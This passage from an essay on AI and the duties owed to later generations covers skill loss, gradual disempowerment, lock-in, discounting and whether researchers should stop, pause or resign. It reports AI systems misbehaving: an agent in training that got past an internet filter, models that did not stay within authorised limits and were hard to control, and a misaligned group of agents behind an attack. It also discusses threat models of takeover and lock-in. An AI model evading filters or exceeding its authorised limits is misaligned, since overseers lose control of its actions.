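The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI, and neither group was significantly worse after it was removed. The confidence intervals rule out a loss as large as the one in the Polish study (an odds ratio of 0.69), though the two studies counted different things. A smaller loss is still possible. At the lower end of the interval for experienced doctors, the detection rate would have fallen from 28.3 to about 23 per cent.

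The trial was small and not randomised, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. More importantly for later generations, every doctor had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. The trial therefore provides no evidence about doctors who have never worked without AI, and staff in that position are the ones who matter in the long run in the ministry example.

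People can lose a skill without losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigators who rely on GPS and can no longer steer by the stars. A lost skill leads to subordination only when people needed it to check the machine or to replace it. Doctors need their skills for both. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, doctors scored 76 per cent on written diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. A hospital that took this result at face value would see little reason to keep doctors involved in the decision, even though the trial used written cases rather than patients. A ministry that compared its officials with its software might reason the same way.

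Organisations may not notice what they have lost. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls this capability masking. The AI's output looks as good as the old work, so managers conclude that it has replaced the old skill and stop hiring beginners. The work continues, but fewer people each year understand how it is done, and the loss becomes visible only when something breaks. Rohde offers no new data but cites a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI tools but believed they had been faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19 per cent figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to test whether institutions could manage without AI rather than ask them.

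### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would let things get that far. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that gradual scenarios include reinforcing feedback, in which each loss leads to another, but no feedback that works against the trend. As a result, he argues, they describe a society that slides towards disaster while people look on.

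Jedlička argues that people respond to what they think is happening as well as to what is happening. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could lead people to restrict it long before it was able to. Jedlička calls such a break in social life a "social singularity". Predicting disempowerment could then help prevent it.

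Belief can also turn into organised conflict. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI, and other protesters have gone on hunger strike or tried to spoil companies' training data. Jedlička expects conflict between a bloc of people whose income depends on AI and a bloc who have lost work or independence to it. Many in the second bloc would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Because countries differ in their laws and institutions, some would probably adopt AI much more slowly than others.

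Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes on AI, cultural resistance and protest, and they believe that people can still intervene, so the charge that proponents describe only reinforcing feedback is slightly overstated. But they expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because people who resist the pressure to adopt it "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". If some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might be those whose citizens had the least influence.

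How strong this answer is depends on who is competing. A company that keeps expensive staff can go bankrupt within a year or two. A country that grows more slowly than its rivals doesn't disappear, but over several generations the difference becomes enormous. If a cautious country grows by 2 per cent a year and a less cautious rival by 5 per cent, the rival's economy gains on it by a factor of

(1.05 / 1.02)ᵗ

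after t years. That is about 2.4 after 30 years and about 18 after a century. A cautious country could live with the first figure, but after a century it might be unable to defend itself or to refuse the rival's terms. Competition is therefore a better argument about great-grandchildren than about anybody now at work.

Holding back is also a competitive disadvantage only when rivals don't do the same. If a rule binds every film studio, none of them loses its place in the market by following it, and a union that bargains with the whole industry can ask for such a rule. Countries would need a treaty, which is much harder to get and to enforce. Competition may sometimes favour caution, because a firm that has kept its experts can carry on when the software fails. But the firm has to pay those experts every year, and it may go out of business before a failure happens.

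Timing probably matters more than either side allows. Let D be a society's dependence on AI, from 0 to 1. Suppose that people's grievances grow in proportion to D, and that their leverage, such as the harm a strike can do, shrinks in proportion to 1 − D. The force of their resistance is then

D × (1 − D)

This is greatest, at 0.25, when D is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 when D is 0.9, although people then have far more to complain about. The formula is only an illustration, but it fits both accounts. Jedlička's examples come from societies that still needed the protesters, whereas Kulveit and colleagues imagine protest against a state that no longer needs them and can predict unrest before it starts.

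Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacks. Jedlička also accepts that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out, and that even a peaceful society could lose control permanently. The critique makes a gradual loss of control without unrest look unlikely, but it gives no reason to expect resistance to succeed. If people resisted late, they might lose to a government or company that no longer needed them.

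### Measuring whether people could go back

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much institutions rely on AI. They would measure AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision. They would also track the complexity of legislation and the proportion of popular culture that people still make. These measures would show how much control people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back.

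Reversal needs its own tests, and the design of the Norwegian trial suggests the simplest one, which is to take the AI away and see how people perform. For the water ministry, let R be the number of days that the towns could safely live on stored water and fixed allocations, and let T now be the number of days that officials would need to take over the essential work. The margin is

R − T

If R is 30 days and T is 10, the ministry has 20 days to spare. If T grows by two days a year, that margin will be gone in ten years, even if the water supply remains excellent throughout. Other measurements would show different kinds of loss.

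| What to find out | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Can officials catch the machine's mistakes? | Mix known errors into its recommendations | Officials approve most of the errors |
| Is anyone learning the work? | Count the officials under 40 who have done each job unaided in the past year | The number falls towards zero |
| Do people's decisions take effect? | Follow what happens after officials, courts or parliament overrule the system | The old allocation returns |
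| Can people understand the rules? | Ask lawyers and farmers to apply them without AI | They disagree or give up |
| Would anyone pay for a return? | Publish its cost and length each year | Both grow faster than the budget |

A good result on one row doesn't guarantee good results on the others. Officials might catch every planted error and still have no successors, or parliament might overrule the system once a year on matters nobody cares about. The ministry would have an incentive to make the tests easy, so an outside body should choose the dates and the errors. At least one test should fall in a dry month, when the decisions are hardest. It could begin in a single district with the AI system on standby, so that a failure would not leave the towns without water.

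## What present researchers owe to later generations

Officials who failed such a test in the fourth generation would not be to blame, because they would have inherited the software, and their own lack of practice, from people who could have arranged things differently. By then the engineers who designed the system, and the researchers whose methods they used, would be long dead, and nobody in the river towns could question them or vote them out. If those researchers owe the towns anything, they have to act on it while they are alive.

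### Why the duty falls on researchers

Many people help to create a technology, but researchers stand out because they contribute a great deal, can foresee the results better than most people, and act while the results can still change. Subscribers who help to pay for an AI model have little idea where it will lead, and a historian two centuries later may know exactly what happened but will be too late to change it.

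In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) starts from the morality that applies to everybody. People are responsible for what they intend and for some side effects. Someone who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk is reckless, and someone who creates one without noticing, when they should have, is negligent. Her example is a person who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer. If he never considers that the fire might spread, he is negligent, and if he considers it and doesn't care, he is reckless. Either way, he is responsible for the damage beyond his land.

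By this standard, an engineer who built the towns' water system without asking how officials would run the pumps if it failed would be negligent. An engineer who learned that officials couldn't run them and delivered the system anyway would be reckless, unless the benefits justified the risk. Douglas accepts that they sometimes do, as when a driver speeds through a city to get a seriously injured person to hospital.

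Scientists have often claimed to be exempt from social responsibility. In 1947 the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that scientists can meet the challenge of understanding nature only if they accept no handicaps, which Douglas takes to include worrying about social consequences. Some roles do reduce ordinary duties. A defence lawyer needn't report a client's past crimes, because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering crime, but science has no such arrangement. Nor does the pursuit of knowledge justify every harm, since nobody would hand over children for chemical tests. Outsiders couldn't easily take over the responsibility, because scientists make many important choices in the middle of a project. Outsiders would have to follow the work at every stage, with the power to change it, and scientists would lose their independence. Douglas concludes that scientists must either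 carry the responsibility or give up much of their autonomy. According to Douglas's *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (2021), official statements of scientists' duties have also come to tie the freedom to do research to social responsibility.

Her best evidence that scientists can foresee what others can't comes from the first test of a plutonium bomb. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Hans Bethe worked through the problem and found that such a reaction was impossible. Probably no one outside the project would have raised the question, let alone answered it.

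Experts can also be badly wrong. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. This is a good reason for experts to leave wide margins for error, but it doesn't excuse them from looking ahead, because everybody else knew even less.

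Bethe's question also had an answer in physics, whereas a country's ability to take back decisions it has handed to machines depends on ministers, companies and voters as well as on the machines. An AI researcher may know better than anyone whether a model will resist shutdown, but a historian may know more about how ministries lose their skills. The argument from foresight is therefore strongest for the technical part of the danger.

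Individual responsibility is also hard to assign because thousands of people contribute to any important AI system, and a company could replace most of those who left. Politi (2024), in *The collective responsibilities of science*, points out that scientists have duties both to knowledge and to society, but little guidance on which comes first. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) warns that responsibility can be lost when AI systems move from research into places where oversight is fragmented. In *The Aims of Science and Responsible Research* (2018), Douglas holds the scientific community to more demanding standards than its individual members. That seems right, because if a thousand researchers each leave responsibility to the other 999, the result is the same as if they had all agreed to it.

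### What the duty asks them to protect

Hans Jonas set out an ambitious version of this duty in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984). He argued that older moral theories dealt mainly with neighbours and contemporaries because human action didn't reach much further. Modern technology can change the lives of people in the distant future, who can do nothing in return. Jonas therefore compared the duty to a parent's responsibility for a newborn, and proposed that people act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

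Jonas used the word "genuine" to extend the duty beyond survival. He wanted later people to remain capable of responsibility themselves, which rules out the passive condition Danaher fears. In his view, researchers could fail the river towns even if every inhabitant was happy, because earlier generations might have shaped what the inhabitants wanted.

Jonas also thought that when humanity itself is at stake, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. In *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, Ehni (2008) contrasts Jonas's position with moral scepticism while discussing how the freedom of science conflicts with the duty to avoid harm. Jonas's rule has a weakness as a guide to decisions, because there are also bad forecasts for giving up a technology, such as a pandemic that AI could have stopped.

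"Genuine human life" also needs a definition, and a generation that fixed one for all time would be imposing its values on later generations. A more modest version of the obligation avoids this by requiring only that researchers leave later people the practical ability to decide how to live, including the ability to reverse what earlier generations decided for them. Researchers can meet this obligation without knowing what those people will want.

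### Acting before the effects are clear

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended allowing for this ignorance, rather than trying to remove it, by making choices that are easy to correct if they turn out badly.

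*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) discusses self-reproducing robots that evolve in the real world. Software mixes the design files of two "parent" robots or makes random changes to one, and printers and robot arms build the offspring. Robots that do their task well have more offspring. Engineers design this process rather than the individual robots, which evolve in directions that nobody can fully predict.

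Eiben and colleagues describe a "domination risk" from robots that reproduce and evolve. The robots might become superior to people and start to arrange human life, perhaps kindly, as a parent decides where a child may play. People might suffer no physical harm but would lose some of their autonomy. The researchers suggest allowing reproduction only in a few centres, where staff could inspect new robots and halt the whole process with a kill switch. Engineers could build in this restriction at the start without knowing how the robots would evolve, but imposing it would be much harder once robots were reproducing elsewhere. Even with a kill switch, people might grow too fond of the robots to use it.

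Eiben and colleagues warn that it will most probably be too late to start thinking about these problems once they arise. They are less sure how far the designers would be responsible for what happened several robot generations later. Douglas's account suggests an answer. The designers couldn't foresee each new robot, but they could foresee that the process would produce surprises, just as a person who lights a fire in a dry summer can foresee the danger without knowing which way the wind will blow.

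In 2021, Eiben and colleagues expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve at least partly on their own to appear within a decade. They did not estimate the chance that such robots would come to dominate people, which remains speculative. That possibility is reason enough for a precaution as small as a kill switch, but giving up a whole field of research would require much stronger evidence.

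### Why the choices might be unusually lasting

Most political arrangements eventually end because rulers die, their heirs want different things, officials reinterpret the founding documents, or rebels or invaders overthrow them. *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that Forethought dates to October 2022, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these causes of change. Machines could preserve a digital record of a ruler's aims by comparing copies and repairing errors. AI systems that pursued those aims wouldn't age, and other systems could check them for drift. If an institution run by such systems also had enough economic and military power to defeat its opponents, it could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years.

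Lock-in doesn't have to last that long to matter. If a regime has the same chance h of falling in each year, the chance that it survives t years is

(1 − h)ᵗ

and it lasts 1/h years on average. With a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, a regime lasts 50 years on average and has about a 13 per cent chance of surviving a century. If machines cut the yearly chance to 0.01 per cent, it lasts 10,000 years on average and has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a thousand.

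The report argues that this is technically possible, which is far from showing that it is likely. It would require AGI, reliable alignment with the institution's aims, and an institution too strong for anyone to challenge. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls its author's earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". The 2022 report is much more detailed, but nobody has yet seen an institution run by AI last even a decade.

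If lock-in is possible, Collingridge's dilemma gets worse. He described late correction as expensive, but after lock-in it would be impossible. Researchers who would normally leave a mistake for their successors to fix might be the last people able to fix it.

### Whether people not yet born could have a complaint

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described what he called the non-identity problem. It starts from Shiller's point about pollution, that large choices change which children are born. A woman in the river towns, for example, might have great-grandparents who met only because the system gave them neighbouring flats. Without machine rule, she would not exist. If her life is worth living, machine rule hasn't made her worse off, so it is hard to say how the researchers harmed her.

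Parfit, like Shiller, thought that an outcome could be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. This view explains what is wrong with pollution, but it helps less here, because the people in the river towns are comfortable and might be richer than people in a country that governed itself. It supports a duty to them only if freedom is part of what makes a life go well.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka gives a closer example, in which a couple accept money to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child wouldn't otherwise exist, and its life may be worth living, but most people think the couple do something terribly wrong. One explanation is that nobody may deliberately put a person in that position, even if the alternative is that the person never lives. Someone who agrees with Sparrow that the subjects of a kind machine are slaves can say the same about the woman in the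 river towns, though anyone who agrees with Luck that the right kind of ruler may dominate people probably won't.

The problem also has limits. Children already at school may live under whatever arrangements the next few decades bring, and no choice made now will change who they are. And a later government that could return control to the people but refused would be harming people who already existed.

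Corey Katz asks in *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity* (2017) whether the living dominate later generations in Pettit's sense. His question was prompted by claims that people who cause climate change dominate those who will live with it. He separates domination as a relationship between two parties from domination as an outcome that people should reduce, and finds the second more convincing when the parties are never alive at the same time.

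Every generation sets the terms on which the next one starts, and unborn people can't object. If that were enough for domination, every generation would dominate all later ones and unfreedom would be everywhere, an objection Carter raised to a similar theory. But a generation's power normally ends when its members die, and their grandchildren can repeal their laws. Machines that kept enforcing a dead generation's wishes would remove that limit, so the charge of domination is much more plausible for lock-in than for ordinary inheritance.

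### How much a distant harm should count

Economists usually give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate r, a harm t years away has the weight

1 / (1 + r)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a harm 200 years away counts for about 1/370 as much as the same harm today. At that rate, someone in 1826 could have valued one neighbour's freedom as highly as the freedom of 370 people living now.

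Whether this is reasonable depends on why people discount. A common formula, which goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, divides the rate into two parts:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is the discount for time itself, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If δ is 1 per cent, η is 1 and g is 2 per cent, r is 3 per cent. The growth term, ηg, makes sense for money because an extra hundred pounds means less to a rich person than to a poor one. It doesn't make sense for subordination, because doubling people's wealth doesn't halve their lack of freedom.

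Without that part, the rate in this example is 1 per cent, and a harm 200 years away keeps about a seventh of its weight. Ramsey thought even discounting for time alone was indefensible and came from "weakness of the imagination". The risk that humanity will not survive to suffer the harm is still a good reason for a small discount. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the harm keeps about 82 per cent of its weight.

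### Whether researchers can know enough

Even people who care equally about every generation may not know how to help the distant ones. Someone in 1826 planning for the present day would have guessed wrong about almost everything, from transport to medicine. Wiener doubted that an individual scientist could see where a line of research leads.

But a person in 1826 could have safely predicted that people today wouldn't want to be slaves, and the modest version of the duty needs only that kind of knowledge. Not knowing what later generations will need is also a reason to leave the decision to them. Lock-in would also be easier to foresee than most distant effects. The consequences of an ordinary choice mix with thousands of others and become impossible to trace, whereas a locked-in regime would persist because somebody had designed it to.

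Ignorance is more damaging when researchers choose how to meet this duty. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that enforcing a pause in AI development might require a strong system of control and push the future toward totalitarianism. Researchers who supported a pause could then help cause the kind of lasting rule they were trying to prevent. So the duty still stands, but ignorance makes any particular plan for meeting it much less certain.

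### What delay would cost the living

Bostrom's main argument is that people now alive have a strong claim to the benefits of superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligent medicine could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because they would keep the low death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

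(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Let p be the initial risk, s the rate at which it declines, m₀ the present death rate (1/40 a year) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best time to launch is

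t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately if this is negative. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives no wait for an initial risk of 5 per cent, about eight months for 20 per cent and about nine years for 50 per cent. Discounting at 3 per cent lengthens the wait, because the extra centuries of life are also in the future. People who discount the future to dismiss posterity's claim have to reduce the claim of the living for the same reason.

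A simple calculation sets the two claims against each other. Suppose that a year's delay cuts the probability of permanent subordination by Δp. Let V be the number of years for which people would be subordinate, f the share of each year's value that subordination would destroy, and c the cost of the delay in years of value. The delay breaks even when

Δp × f × V = c

If subordination would destroy everything worth having, a delay that cuts the risk by one percentage point and gives up one year of value breaks even when 100 years of future are at stake. This assumes that all years count equally, that the population stays the same size, and that the delay creates no new dangers.

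Life in the river towns is comfortable, so f may be well below 1. The cost may also be far from one year. On Bostrom's figures, about 2.5 per cent of people would die during the delay and miss some 1,400 years each, for an average net loss of about 34 years per person. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the loss would be about half a year.

| Cost of a year's delay, per person | Break-even if subordination destroys all value | Break-even if it destroys a tenth |
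|---|---|---|
| One year | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| 34 years (life expectancy of 1,400) | 3,400 years | 34,000 years |
| Half a year (life expectancy of 60) | 50 years | 500 years |

Anyone who takes seriously a lock-in lasting millions of years will find the delay worthwhile in every row. But if we discount at 3 per cent, all future years together are worth only about 33 present years, so a delay that loses one year can't be worthwhile however long the subordination lasts. Whether to accept the delay depends far more on how long subordination would last, and on whether we count distant years, than on the size of the risk.

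In Bostrom's work, the case for delay depends heavily on whose interests count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of existing people. In 2003, he calculated that for a utilitarian who counts every future life, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* cites his view that such utilitarians should make reducing that risk "priority number one, two, three and four", but argues that many other efforts may be about as valuable.

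Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets aside the view that counts future people. In a preface to the forum version, he says he did this to keep the text from growing even longer, and he doesn't claim that the paper settles policy. A critic on its LessWrong page still expects people to quote it in favour of speeding up AI, although it assumes away most of the moral problems. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so not everyone alive today wants AI accelerated on their behalf.

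The paper is also about extinction, but subordination divides the interests of the generations more sharply. A launch that kills everyone harms the living as well as later generations, whereas one that produces a kind machine ruler may give the living their cures and leave their descendants under a master they never chose. A launch could therefore look good for everyone alive and still betray later generations.

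But Bostrom's optimism about medicine weakens that conflict. People who expected to live for 1,400 years would spend nearly all that time under the arrangements they had accepted to get there. They would be the later generations themselves, so they would have their own reasons to insist on keeping the power to change their minds.

### What governments have promised

UNESCO's 1997 declaration on responsibilities towards future generations asks present generations to make every effort to ensure that later ones are fully free to choose their political, economic and social systems. This is very close to the modest version of the duty. The Declaration on Future Generations, which United Nations members adopted with the Pact for the Future in September 2024, asks governments to use science and foresight and to consider the long-term effects of their policies.

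Neither declaration is legally binding, and neither gives unborn people a representative who can block decisions. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule their decisions.

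## Whether researchers should stop, slow down, build safeguards or speak out

Researchers who accept a duty to later generations still have to choose how to act on it. They could stop the work, slow it down together with their rivals, stay in their laboratories to make the machines safer, warn the public, or leave the decision to governments. These options can conflict, because a researcher who resigns in protest can no longer build safeguards, but staying to build them also helps to produce the machines.

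### Stopping

If Sparrow is right that even a friendly superintelligence would be a master, the remedy is to avoid building one, since making it friendlier wouldn't solve the problem. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached a similar conclusion in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in the April 2000 issue of Wired. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot or microbe that reproduces could spread after its makers had lost control of it. He was also disturbed by a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, that described people becoming so dependent on machines that switching them off would be suicide.

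Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up research that was too dangerous. He pointed out that the United States had abandoned biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and he wanted inspections and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take. The best argument for stopping is that it doesn't depend on anyone solving alignment, or on any institution keeping control of a machine more capable than itself.

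John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied to Joy the same year. They accused him of tunnel vision for projecting the technology forward without considering the governments, courts, markets and campaigners that would redirect it. Their best example was genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable a year earlier. Since then, Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds and consumers had begun boycotts.

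Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy was right about crops, but it assumes that society notices a danger in time and still has the power to respond. Shoppers could hurt Monsanto because it needed their money, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes companies that no longer need customers' money. The reply also helps Joy, because if public pressure can change a whole industry's course, Sutton is wrong to call machine successors inevitable, and a campaign to stop has some chance of success.

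### If one researcher leaves

The usual objection to stopping is that other people will carry on. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, told The New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

Invented numbers show when the excuse is true. Suppose that 2,000 researchers can do the most advanced work, and that together they need 60 months to build a machine nobody could later overrule. If a share s of their work disappears and isn't replaced, the delay in months is

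60 / (1 − s) − 60

| Who withdraws | Who replaces them | Work lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | One person, 95% as productive | 0.0025% | About an hour |
| One laboratory with 400 researchers | Rivals hire 300 of them | 5% | About 3 months |
| 1,000 researchers across all laboratories | Employers find only 200 substitutes | 40% | 40 months |

In the last row, each person who withdraws accounts for about 1.2 days of delay, roughly 27 times the delay from a researcher who leaves alone, mainly because employers run out of substitutes. So a thousand people could each be right that leaving alone would change almost nothing, even though leaving together would delay the machine by more than three years.

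The example treats researchers as interchangeable, but the best ones are not. It also assumes that people do all the research. If AI did half of it, the same walkout would remove only 20 per cent of the work and cause a delay of 15 months. Anthropic says Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its systems. Writing code is only part of research, but researchers probably have more bargaining power now than they will later.

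Some philosophers deny that being replaceable is an excuse. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Judging only by the consequences, it seems he should accept, but Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility people have for their own actions. George may therefore be right to refuse, but his refusal doesn't protect anyone from the weapons.

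### Slowing down together

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It says that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let them all slow down together. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

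The statement calls for the ability to slow down but doesn't ask anyone to do so yet, which helps explain why so many people could sign it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories who disagree with one another. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

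In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

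His best argument is that researchers could now make good use of a pause. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes that with an extra year or two, researchers could greatly reduce the risk.

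Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He admitted that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law often stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Agreement between governments looks even harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Beijing had some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

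Other critics think slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. These critics have a point about subordination, because extra time could make a machine safer without making anyone outside the company better able to overrule it. A slowdown that preserved the lead of a few companies would also not address Forethought's worry that a few people could rule through their machines.

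### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI held back several times in 2026. In August, it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepared its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

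Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company postponed pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. That makes the delay better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which came when its models were already causing alarm.

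Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help build later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company produced such a model every 120 days and the wait stopped all progress, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12 per cent and 90 days by 75 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait.

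Neither Anthropic nor Google stopped releasing models altogether. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic released two frontier models in November before pausing further general releases. Google released four between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile commentary on Amodei's plan. One would expect this pattern if a company slows down alone, but it doesn't show that Google sped up in response.

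In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen unnamed sources said the companies' unreleased models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of them thought the companies should stop training new models. Others considered keeping the best models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would also give a company's leaders the exclusive access that Forethought thinks could help a plotter. An Anthropic spokesperson objected for a different reason, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

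### Building safeguards from inside

People who build AI because they fear it usually argue that somebody will build it anyway, so it should be somebody careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that the size of the risk depends on how developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He says a leading company can develop better methods and press its rivals to adopt them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says that those companies then take more interest in those practices.

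Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has fully kept it, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei concedes that a leading company also speeds up the field, which is a serious problem for the strategy. It is hard to see why rivals would copy Anthropic's safety practices if they would have built the same machines just as fast without it, and any strong influence it does have on them has probably affected their speed too. Advocates of the strategy have to show that Anthropic's effect on safety is larger than its effect on speed, but nobody has measured either.

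Anthropic's retreat from its pledge is evidence against the strategy. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the promise and said that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. That condition may seldom be met, since Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can defend the change by saying that a pause would hand the lead to somebody less careful, but the same reasoning would apply at every later stage, including the last one before people lost control.

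The November delay shows that Anthropic can still hold back for six weeks without the pledge. Amodei rejects stopping entirely because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Joy wrote much the same about his own software in 2000. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects Anthropic to recognise when it should stop, and a company with shareholders and a product to sell has strong reasons not to.

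### Speaking out and resigning

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everybody. According to NDTV, he left before his shares had vested, so he gave up money he could have had by staying. This makes his forecast hard to dismiss as marketing, though it could still be wrong.

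The best argument for speaking out is that insiders see things that voters and ministers can't. Speaking out may also help researchers coordinate, because people who privately want to slow down may not know how many colleagues agree with them. Alberto credits Coxon's resignation with making concern about AI safety mainstream shortly before Amodei's essay appeared. That may be right, but the Hugging Face attack had been in the news since July, and nobody can separate their effects.

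A researcher who resigns also loses access to the systems and a say in decisions about them. If everyone who worries about a laboratory leaves it, the people who remain will be those who worry least. Resigning hurt Hinton's influence less than it would hurt most researchers', because he was already famous and did not need a job at a company to make people listen.

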